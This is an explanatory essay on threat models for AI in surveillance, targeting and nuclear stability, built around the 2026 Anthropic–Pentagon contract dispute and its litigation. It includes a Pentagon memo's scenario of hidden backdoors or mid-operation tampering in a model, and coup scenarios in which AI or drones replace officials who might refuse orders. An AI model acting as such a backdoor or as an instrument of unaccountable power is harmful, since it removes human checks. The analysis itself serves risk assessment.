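# Threat models for AI-enabled surveillance, military and cyber operations

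## What a threat model is and what the warnings say

Governments, armies and criminals use artificial intelligence to watch people, pick military targets and break into computer networks. AI companies, officials and researchers warn that the technology will make all of this more dangerous, but some of their warnings are much more specific than others. Some identify an attacker, a tool and a victim, while others mention only a technology and a feared outcome, without explaining how one would lead to the other.

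A threat model describes who could cause a harm, with what capability, by which steps, against whom and with what result. Security engineers have long written threat models for computer systems because they cannot defend against every conceivable attacker and have to choose which ones to plan for.

"AI enables mass surveillance" is a warning, but it is too vague to be a threat model, because almost anything a government does with a computer would fit it. A more specific version would be that a police force buys phone-location records from a commercial broker, uses a language model to match the phones to names, obtains a list of the people who attended one demonstration, and sends officers to their homes. A sceptic can dispute specific steps in this version, and someone could check the objections. For example, the model might match too many phones to the wrong people, or the force might already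 own software that does the job as well.

Six questions bring a warning to this level of detail:

1. Who acts? A state agency with a budget and legal powers can do things that a lone amateur cannot, and has different reasons for doing them.
2. What does AI let them do?
3. By which steps does harm follow? A list of demonstrators injures nobody until someone acts on it.
4. Who suffers the harm, and how badly?
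5. What could the actor do without AI?
6. What observation would count against the scenario? If no test result or historical record could make its author less confident, the scenario is closer to a worry than to a prediction.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. If a police analyst can identify five demonstrators a day by hand and two hundred with a language model, the uplift on that task is fortyfold. Experimenters can measure uplift fairly directly by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use AI.

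Marginal risk is how much more harm we should expect from an actor who has AI than from the same actor with only older tools. The idea in this form comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which set out a framework for assessing it. Under the framework, analysts should identify the threat, then describe the existing risk and defences, and only then present evidence of what the new models add. They should also consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and state their assumptions. The paper found that most of the published misuse studies it assessed left out some of these steps. Researchers still dispute how much proof the framework should require before anyone acts on a warning.

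Marginal risk is not always proportional to uplift. A police force that can identify forty times as many demonstrators, but has only enough officers for five home visits a day, will not visit more people, although it may choose them differently. A small uplift to each of thousands of fraudsters could add more harm than a large uplift to a single agency. Both uplift and marginal risk also depend on the baseline. A new model may add a great deal to what an actor could do with a search engine but very little to what the actor could already do with last year's models.

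What an actor gains from AI also depends on the form in which they use it. An agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps with software tools and little human direction, so a user can hand over a whole job instead of asking one question at a time. An open-weight model is a model whose files anyone can download and run, outside its developer's control. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account bans that a developer uses to limit misuse of its model. They work best when the developer runs the model itself and can see what customers ask it to do. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers do not need an account with the developer, so account bans do not affect them.

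### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 two warnings about AI became the subject of a contract dispute and then of two lawsuits. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Government hacking was therefore not in dispute.

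The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and make Claude available to the department "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. Both depended on the wording of the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its policy there. This helps to explain why the two sides spent three months exchanging draft clauses.

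Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, are not yet reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving that reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

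The division was less neat in Amodei's private emails. The district court found that he argued in them that Claude was not safe for either use, and that Anthropic worried Claude might collect more information about Americans than the official using it had intended. Better engineering could in principle prevent that kind of malfunction, but the objection from democratic values would remain even if Claude worked perfectly.

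Pentagon officials replied that the choice was not Anthropic's to make. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, denied that the department wanted to use AI for either purpose. Common Dreams quoted him calling that narrative "fake" and the demand for "all lawful purposes" a "simple, commonsense request". The demand reflected a real concern about command. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike that. Amodei answered that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and the court found no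 evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

If the Pentagon did not want to do either thing, it may still have had reasons to refuse a contract that ruled them out. One is the principle about command, since an official may reject a supplier's veto over an act he never plans to commit. Another is that the two sides may have meant different things by the same words.

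### How the dispute unfolded

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it. The Pentagon sent new contract language, but Anthropic said it made "virtually no progress" on its two concerns (Fortune, 2026).

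Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The talks continued in some form, and on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

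OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, and Amodei dismissed the deal's protections as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later reached the press. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September the Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that 90% of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). What the Pentagon can do without Claude depends on its other suppliers, so one supplier's refusal reduces the risk of surveillance or unreliable weapons only to the extent that its replacements also refuse or sell something less capable. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors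 and that none of them had raised such concerns.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and breached the procurement statute. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was likely to appeal. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court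 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

The litigation also tested a threat model in which Anthropic was the attacker. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. The scenario had an actor, a capability and a sequence of steps, so it could be refuted. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before use. Government lawyers did not rebut this evidence. They conceded that Claude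 was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that they could not trust the company. That claim is much harder to check, and the district court gave it little weight.

### What the parties meant by "mass surveillance"

Neither ruling settled what the two original warnings cover. To illustrate the surveillance warning, Amodei wrote that under current law the US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble this scattered data into a picture of any person's life, "automatically and at massive scale". US agencies do buy data of this kind. If the purchase is lawful, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes does not prevent it. A Pentagon official who took "mass surveillance" to mean surveillance that the law forbids could use Claude to analyze the purchased records and sincerely deny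 conducting mass surveillance, while Amodei would describe the same project as exactly what he had refused to support.

It is also hard to say how many people a search of purchased records must cover to count as mass surveillance. One suspect is clearly too few and every adult in the country is clearly enough, but Amodei sets no threshold between them in his public statement. In the same statement, he supports lawful foreign intelligence work, in which an analyst may come across information about many Americans without looking for them.

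The phrase "autonomous weapons" has the same problem. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The denial, as the radio station WFMD quoted it, concerned weapons "that operate without human involvement". An autonomous weapon, in the usual sense, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Someone still has to activate it, so the denial covers such a weapon only if activating it doesn't count as "involvement".

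Amodei's surveillance warning only partly answers the six questions. He identifies an actor (the US government), a capability (linking scattered records) and the first few steps, but he does not describe what any official does with the resulting picture of a person's life, or to whom. He gives only part of the comparison with life before AI, which is that the records are already on sale and AI lets the government assemble them faster and on a larger scale. He names no observation that would count against the scenario.

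The warning about weapons is the easier of the two to test, because trials could disprove its prediction that a present-day model in control of targeting would make mistakes that endanger American troops and civilians. But the statement gives no error rate or comparison with human soldiers' errors that an outsider could use to judge when a model had become reliable enough.

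## How AI could widen surveillance

Most warnings about AI and surveillance, including Amodei's, are based on the argument that AI reduces the labour surveillance requires. Governments and companies already hold detailed records on most people in rich countries, but those records harm nobody until someone examines them. That used to require paid staff, so agencies looked closely only at people they had some reason to pick. A language model can read everyone else's records for a small fee.

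In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which captures what they say. Phones, bank cards and apps made surveillance widespread years ago, but spying remained limited because a person had to listen to and interpret each conversation. AI can do that work by summarising conversations and sorting them by topic. Officials could then search existing recordings to find out who discussed a subject last month or who plans to attend a protest.

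Much of the data that governments collect goes unread. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that law enforcement accessed about 5.4% of the reports on large cash transactions filed from 2014 to 2023. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, recalled in an interview excerpted by New Savanna (2026) that one intelligence agency would need eight million analysts to process the data it collects in a year, though he could not remember which agency. These figures do not prove that a lack of staff was the reason. Some reports go unread because they contain nothing worth an investigator's time.

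In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, host Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of running a model over every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units of data a model processes) and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. The total is about $315 per camera, or roughly $30 billion, a year. He expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut the annual cost to $300 million within two years. His estimate excludes the cost of obtaining the feeds, many of which belong to shops and householders, and of acting on what the model finds. But mass surveillance without AI was expensive as well. East Germany used about 1% of its population as informants, on top of the full-time staff of its secret police, the Stasi, according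 to Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal blog post by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak.

In all four scenarios below, AI makes surveillance material cheap to read. The scenarios differ in who pays for the reading and what happens to the people the AI flags.

### A democratic government builds files on everyone

1. A defence or police agency buys location, browsing and app records from commercial brokers, without a warrant.
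2. A language model links the records to names, social media posts and transcripts.
3. An official asks an open question, such as who is likely to join a protest against immigration raids.
4. The model returns a list of names.
5. Officials put those people on a watchlist, refuse them an immigration benefit, search them at the border or send an officer to their door.

Amodei's statement covers the start of this chain, and Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* covers the end, including the watchlists and home visits. It also describes how US agencies were already combining datasets with Palantir software, which typically linked records through a shared identifier such as a phone number. A language model can also use what people wrote and how they wrote it, and it needs fewer analysts. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor domestic groups and kept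 files on at least 100,000 Americans. A model would remove most of that staffing cost.

AI could also weaken a safeguard on searches of intercepted communications. Some rules apply when an analyst types in an American's name or number, and each such search leaves a record. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that if an analyst asked a model who is organising a protest, it could find a person without anyone entering that person's name.

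The scenario offers little evidence that any agency intends to do this. The Pentagon denies it, and mass surveillance is already unlawful, according to Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026). But the Pentagon does not count its data purchases as mass surveillance, according to Just Security, and has not revealed how much it buys. Search logs showing that analysts looked up only named suspects would be evidence against the scenario, but outsiders rarely see them.

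### An authoritarian state finds and pressures its critics

1. A security bureau collects posts and messages from people at home and in exile.
2. A model scores them for political sensitivity and helps to identify the people behind anonymous accounts.
3. Officials choose targets from the results.
4. Police question or follow the targets within reach. For those abroad, they visit relatives who stayed behind.
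5. Some of the targets stop writing or organising.

Anthropic bases this scenario on its own records, since it found users linked to the Chinese and Iranian governments doing parts of this work with Claude. The actor and the victims are therefore clearer here than in the other scenarios, but it is harder to see how much risk AI adds, because these states hunted dissidents long before language models existed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but extends their reach and cuts their cost. Similarly, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

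If Klein is right, the harm depends on what a bureau does with the money it saves. It might pursue the same thousand dissidents with fewer analysts, which would leave the dissidents no worse off. Or it might keep its analysts and visit people it once considered too obscure to pursue. Counting investigations cannot distinguish the two, because an investigation may end in a file that nobody opens. Counts of people questioned or detained, before and after the bureau adopted AI, would be much better evidence. If those numbers stayed flat, AI would have saved the state money more than it increased the danger to its critics.

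### A poor state or a private firm builds what once took a large agency

1. A government with a small security service obtains records from the country's phone companies, or a firm gathers data from public sites and brokers.
2. One or two engineers use an AI agent to write software that collects and links the data.
3. A model compiles a dossier on each person of interest.
4. The government uses the dossiers against its opponents, or the firm sells access to clients.
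5. If the AI developer closes the engineers' account, they move to an open-weight model.

AI reduces the labour needed to program surveillance systems as well as to analyse what they collect. The closest real case is a lone consultant in Mali who, according to Anthropic, built such a system for the national security authorities. Patel expects refusals by AI companies to delay such surveillance only briefly, because even models much less capable than the best ones can describe what a camera feed shows.

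A poor state could already buy a finished product from a surveillance vendor. Schneier mentions the spyware company NSO Group, which helps governments hack into phones. Building a system with AI is cheaper, and it frees the state from a foreign supplier who might refuse the sale. AI does not supply the legal power to make a phone company hand over its records. A government that has this power could gain a great deal from one good engineer, while a private firm without it is limited to whatever it can buy or copy.

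Researchers know little about how much AI adds to surveillance capabilities. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that HarmBench and AgentHarm, two standard tests of whether models assist with harmful requests, do not treat surveillance as a separate category, and that no other known benchmark does. The scenario would seem less plausible if small states kept buying foreign systems even after coding agents became cheap, or if the systems they built themselves fell out of use once the consultant left.

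### A leader roots out disloyal officials

Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and police, and any of them can refuse an order or leak it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from this dependence in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). One of their main fears is that a leader will replace such people with AI systems loyal to him alone. Surveillance has a supporting role. In one of their scenarios a head of state uses AI to watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents, until the checks on his power are so weak that he can dissolve the legislature. A leader who cannot yet replace his officials could watch them instead:

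1. He gains access to officials' messages, calls and movements, perhaps on the pretext of stopping leaks.
2. A model ranks the officials by apparent loyalty.
3. He dismisses or prosecutes those at the bottom and promotes people from the top.
4. The remaining officials stop confiding in each other, which makes it harder for them to resist together.
5. He gives an illegal order, such as cancelling an election, and fewer people refuse it.

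The officials suffer first, then everyone they would have protected by refusing orders. Purges predate AI, and Barak mentions the KGB's. But AI might let a leader check every official continually without a large secret police force, which can itself threaten the leader.

This is the most speculative of the four scenarios. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that the dangers they described required AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Reading officials' email requires much less, and Barak argues that automating a bureaucracy does not take "Nobel laureate" intelligence. Detecting disloyalty is harder because it may leave no trace. An official may not know that he would refuse an illegal order until he receives one, and a plotter who expects monitoring will keep his plans off his phone. Researchers could test whether a model can detect disloyalty by giving it old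 correspondence and checking whether it can pick out the officials who later resigned in protest. If it did little better than chance, the scenario's second step would fail. The same monitoring might also help an elected government catch officers planning a coup against it.

### What a 99% accurate system would find

In each of these scenarios, a model picks a few people out of a large population, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose a state is looking for 100 people in a city of a million. The base rate, or the share of the population the state is looking for, is one in 10,000. The state's system correctly classifies 99% of the people it is meant to find and 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 residents, which is 9,999 people. Of the 10,098 people flagged, fewer than 1% are people the state was looking for.

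At five home visits a day, the police would need five and a half years to work through the list. But the system has narrowed a million people down to about 10,000, and a second check could narrow them further. If that check were also 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave about 98 of the people sought and 100 others. In practice, a second check would probably draw on the same records and repeat many of the same errors.

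A surveillance system that is bad at its official purpose can still be dangerous to the public, because the false alarms that waste police time also put 9,999 innocent people under suspicion. Most of them may never find out if an officer reads each file carefully before acting, but if a flag alone is enough to refuse a visa, thousands of people are refused by mistake. An agency that faces no consequences for its false alarms has little reason to reduce them, and Just Security observes that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a wrong one.

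A much larger share of the people flagged are correctly identified when the state is looking for something common. If 200,000 of the million residents oppose the government, the same system flags 198,000 of them and only 8,000 others, so about 96% of the names on its list are correct. The system could therefore be very good at listing a large opposition, even though it is nearly useless for finding a handful of plotters.

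It may be impossible to establish an accuracy figure like 99% for predictions of violence. Just Security notes that if a flagged person never attacks anyone, the agency cannot tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented an attack.

### Whether analysis was ever the limit

A sceptic can accept that AI lets governments read far more files and still doubt that repression will increase. Officers still have to make an arrest, prosecutors have to bring a case, a court has to hear it and someone has to pay for the prison. In Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about banking, estimates that the US federal government could manage only roughly 100 complex prosecutions a year around 1980. If that were still the limit, a million newly readable files might change who faced trial without raising the number.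 On this view, law, budgets and police numbers set the level of repression, so reading more files would not increase it.

Many punishments arguably need hardly any police. Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders open investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. Each AI agent might follow the rules and still be unable to tell that its targets were chosen for political reasons. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* predicts systems that will fine people the moment they break a rule. It also describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man blacklisted over unpaid loans. After cameras recognised him in Beijing, his face, name and ID number appeared on a large electronic billboard. Forethought adds that governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, so cheap AI labour could let a leader enforce existing laws selectively against opponents.

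A government can do serious harm by changing whom it prosecutes, even if it prosecutes no more people. If it prosecuted 100 critics instead of 100 drug traffickers, it would be far more repressive on the same budget.

Legal limits on surveillance also depend partly on how much effort a search takes. McKenzie points out that officials search a database far more readily than they seek a warrant, because a warrant takes a written argument and a trip to a judge, while a database search takes seconds. He cites a roughly 20-year-old article in which ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, described running a million searches a year of a financial database. Barak hopes that AI will strengthen oversight as much as it strengthens surveillance. Patel doubts that citizens will gain as much from AI as the government, which starts with a monopoly on force.

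The reply is convincing for fines, audits, watchlists and lost benefits, which an agency can impose by changing a database entry. It is weaker for imprisonment and killing, which for now still require people willing to carry them out. A state short of such people gains little from identifying more targets. The danger is greater where a state has plenty of willing police and has lacked only a way to identify targets.

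## How military AI could cause large-scale harm

Armies, like police forces, collect more data than their staff can read, and some now use AI to find targets in it. But "military AI" also covers software that schedules aircraft repairs, advises commanders and flies drones. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one of these systems often does not apply to another. Face-recognition software may wrongly match people from some ethnic groups more often than others, while a program that summarises intercepted radio calls is more likely to misinterpret local slang. Warnings of large-scale harm conflate at least five scenarios, which involve different people and have different causes. The autonomous weapons scenario has two versions, one accidental and one political.

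### From finding a target to checking the strike

Military planners divide an attack into a sequence of stages called a kill chain. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives a common version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The attackers first identify a person, vehicle or building and work out why it matters (find), then establish where it is at a particular time (fix). They follow it (track), decide whether to strike and with what (target), strike (engage) and check what they hit (assess).

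Each stage of an attack has traditionally needed people, who slowed it down but also had a chance to notice mistakes. AI speeds up some stages more than others. If software finds 100 targets a day and officers can properly check only 10, the army must either leave the other 90 alone or check less carefully.

### Target lists that outrun the people checking them

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks options for a person to approve. In this scenario it does most of the finding and fixing, and in practice much of the deciding:

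1. An army feeds phone records, intercepted messages and drone footage into a system that scores people and buildings as possible targets.
2. The system proposes targets faster than officers can investigate them.
3. Commanders want to keep up the pace, so officers spend less time on each target.
4. Officers approve nearly everything on the list.
5. The army kills people whom the system misidentified, along with their families and neighbours.

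*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers approving a system's targets in as little as twenty seconds, time they used mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. At that speed, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. If the system were wrong about 10% of them, the officer would have to catch 18 mistakes an hour without looking at the evidence for any target. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, would make the officer even less likely to catch them.

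These systems are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense because a person approves each strike, so Anthropic's contractual limit on such weapons may not have covered them. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects in Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety* that the systems still automate the choice of targets.

The United States has used decision-support systems to speed up targeting in its war against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment* (2026). *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting system. The programme's manager would have to follow general policies on responsible AI, but the rules themselves would let the programme leave the planning phase without any specific document or review showing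 that people can meaningfully oversee the system.

Armies bombed the wrong people long before they had AI, and a good AI targeting system might prevent some of those mistakes. The added risk comes mostly from the extra strikes that a longer target list makes possible. Strike records would count against this scenario if they showed that officers rejected a substantial share of the targets the system proposed and that total civilian deaths did not rise after the army adopted it. A drop in deaths per strike would not be enough evidence, since the total can still rise if there are more strikes.

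### Weapons that choose the wrong target

Autonomous weapons have existed for decades, including missiles that home in on enemy radar. AI lets armies use them against more kinds of target, over larger areas and for longer. The weapon itself then does the tracking, targeting and engaging:

1. A commander launches a group of drones into an area with a description of what to attack.
2. Jamming cuts their link to the operators.
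3. One drone meets something unlike its training data and mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.
4. It attacks, and nobody can call it off.
5. Other drones running the same software make the same mistake, or enemy weapons respond before officers on either side understand what happened.

The last step distinguishes this from ordinary human error, such as a tired soldier's misjudgment, which is usually confined to one person, because a software flaw is present in every copy. Wood and colleagues add that drones in a swarm may behave unpredictably when they lose contact with the others, and that people may be unable to follow the swarm's "reasoning" even afterwards.

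The danger depends on how much of the decision-making is automated. Some systems take over only in the final stage of an attack, after a person has chosen the target or the area. Wood and colleagues think the main concern with these systems is reliability. They point to a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 images, which they calculate equals less than ten hours of film. Running time is a crude measure of training data, because a system can learn more from well-chosen images than from ordinary footage. Trials in smoke, among decoys and near civilians would be much more informative.

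Weapons that plan a whole mission are also hard to supervise. A pilot directing several autonomous aircraft can follow only so much at once, and an air force that wants to fight faster may start to see the pilot as the bottleneck. The scenario would look less likely if realistic trials showed that such weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same conditions and stopped safely when they lost contact.

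### An army that cannot refuse an order

The political version of this scenario needs no malfunction. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, worries that autonomous weapons will let a government use force without needing people willing to carry out its orders:

1. A government builds a large fleet of armed drones that a few people can command.
2. The leader's inner circle gains control of it.
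3. The leader orders the fleet to attack protesters or surround the legislature.
4. The drones carry out an order that many soldiers would have refused.
5. The opposition has no troops to win over, and gives up.

Amodei describes the danger as too few "fingers on the button". He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also worries about democracies, because some of their safeguards work only as long as using force requires many people's cooperation. A leader without AI can buy loyalty or create a special guard, but guards make their own decisions and sometimes turn on the leader.

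Drones still need people to build, arm and repair them, and those people could also refuse. But there are fewer of them than the soldiers the drones replace, and a mechanic may not know what a drone will be used for the next day. Amodei accepts that most drones now used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, so the scenario is a forecast. It would become less plausible if governments designed their fleets so that several independent officials had to authorise an attack and no small group could remove that requirement by changing the software.

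### A crisis that moves faster than its leaders

AI could also help to start a war without choosing a single target, by influencing leaders' judgment of whether an attack is coming:

1. Two nuclear-armed states are in a tense standoff.
2. Each uses AI to interpret sensor data, predict the other's moves and recommend a response.
3. One system mistakes a military exercise for preparations to attack.
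4. The leaders cannot see how it reached that conclusion, but believe they have only minutes to act.
5. They strike, the other side's systems recommend retaliation, and the war may become nuclear.

AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if no state lets a machine launch its missiles. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI in conventional forces could still put pressure on the people making those decisions, partly because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. The US, for example, uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. A cyberattack on one of these satellites, meant to help win a conventional battle, could look like the start of a nuclear war.

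AI can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws. It is much less reliable at inferring what a rival government intends, which is often what leaders most need to know. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that people who rely on these systems may also lose the skill of making such judgments themselves.

Before modern AI, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report an apparent nuclear attack that turned out to be a false alarm. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI adds speed, opacity and bias to such decisions. AI could also reduce the risk of acting on a false alarm if better analysis exposed the error sooner and leaders used the extra minutes to think.

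The danger of a mistake depends on the country. The US and Russia keep nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover an error. Crisis simulations can test whether AI advice makes people more aggressive. The scenario would be much less plausible if leaders in realistic exercises questioned AI warnings as closely as human ones and waited for confirmation from a separate sensor.

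### Hidden nuclear forces that a rival can find

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, meaning a country's ability to retaliate after it has absorbed a nuclear attack. Countries protect that ability by hiding some of their weapons in submarines or on trucks. AI threatens it at the find, fix and track stages:

1. A state uses AI to search satellite, sonar and signals data for a rival's submarines and mobile missiles.
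2. It comes to believe that it could destroy nearly all of them at once, or the rival comes to fear this.
3. The rival puts its forces on higher alert and lets lower-ranking officers launch them.
4. In a crisis, one side fires first because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits, or an officer launches by mistake.

Experts disagree most about whether AI could find nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missile launchers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite images of submarines' wakes. But radar is of little use underwater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers look easier to find, because the US probably already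 has more images of them than its analysts can examine, and AI could help examine the rest. Countries with mobile launchers can respond cheaply by putting netting over roads and using decoy trucks.

An attacker would need near-perfect results against every submarine at once. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is only about 35%. Even at 99% per submarine, the attacker has roughly a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one. The chances would not actually be independent, since one new detection method might expose the whole fleet and one countermeasure might hide it again. The attacker also could not rehearse the strike on the real targets. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) concludes that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could deter an attempt.

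Others are less confident. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* warns that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s, and Amodei doubts that deterrence would hold against a much more powerful AI. The main question is whether attackers improve faster than defenders adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that this could happen, especially if the breakthrough were in analyzing data that a state already collects. Rivals would notice millions of new ocean sensors but might never learn that an intelligence agency had better software.

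A strike that would leave a rival with some nuclear weapons might also tempt some governments. The US has long aimed to limit the damage a nuclear rival could do, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. SIPRI expects large, varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

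Fear of a rival's AI could cause much of the harm, even if the AI is less capable than feared. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries' beliefs about technological progress affect the risks they take with AI in nuclear forces. A government that wrongly thinks a rival can find its missiles may drive its launchers faster or hand launch authority to junior officers, either of which would make accidents more likely. Naval exercises in which submarines repeatedly escaped AI-assisted searches would be evidence against this scenario, but navies have good reason to keep such results secret.

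### Small groups that gain a weapons engineer

In the last scenario the actor is an armed group with drones and explosives but little engineering skill:

1. The group asks an AI model to write or improve the software that guides its drones.
2. It tests the result and has the model correct the faults.
3. It ends up with a more accurate weapon, or one that is harder to jam.
4. It attacks a base, an official or a crowd.

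AI mainly improves the tracking and engaging stages here, by doing the work of an engineer the group could not hire. If the AI's developer blocks the work, the group can try an open-weight model. Anthropic has tested models on simulated versions of such tasks and has caught users doing similar work with Claude, but it says its tests do not measure uplift directly. It also expects many groups to remain short of materials and manufacturing equipment.

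Armed groups can already attack with hand-flown consumer drones, so the risk AI adds comes from attacks that would otherwise have missed or failed. One group with a few drones would cause limited harm. Large-scale harm would require many groups to make the same improvement, or one group to obtain many drones. Researchers could test how much AI helps novices with a harmless drone-navigation task. If novices without AI did just as well using tutorials and ready-made software, the scenario would be much less worrying.

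### The case for building it anyway

In the Department of War (2026) strategy memo that introduced the "any lawful use" clause, Defense Secretary Hegseth made the official case for adopting military AI quickly. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI not doing quite what its users intend). He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and AI agents that can help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

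A country that gives up these weapons does not stop its rivals from building them, and its soldiers may face an enemy who sees and shoots first. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He writes that drones have been key to defending Ukraine, and he supports arming democracies with the tools they need to defeat autocracies.

Supporters also argue that AI can make war less deadly for bystanders and for their own troops. A commander who knows which building holds the enemy has less reason to bomb the whole street, and no pilot dies when an uncrewed aircraft is shot down. Better precision would directly address the fears about target lists and misidentification if it held up in combat. But an army that halved its error rate per strike and tripled its strikes would hit the wrong target 50% more often.

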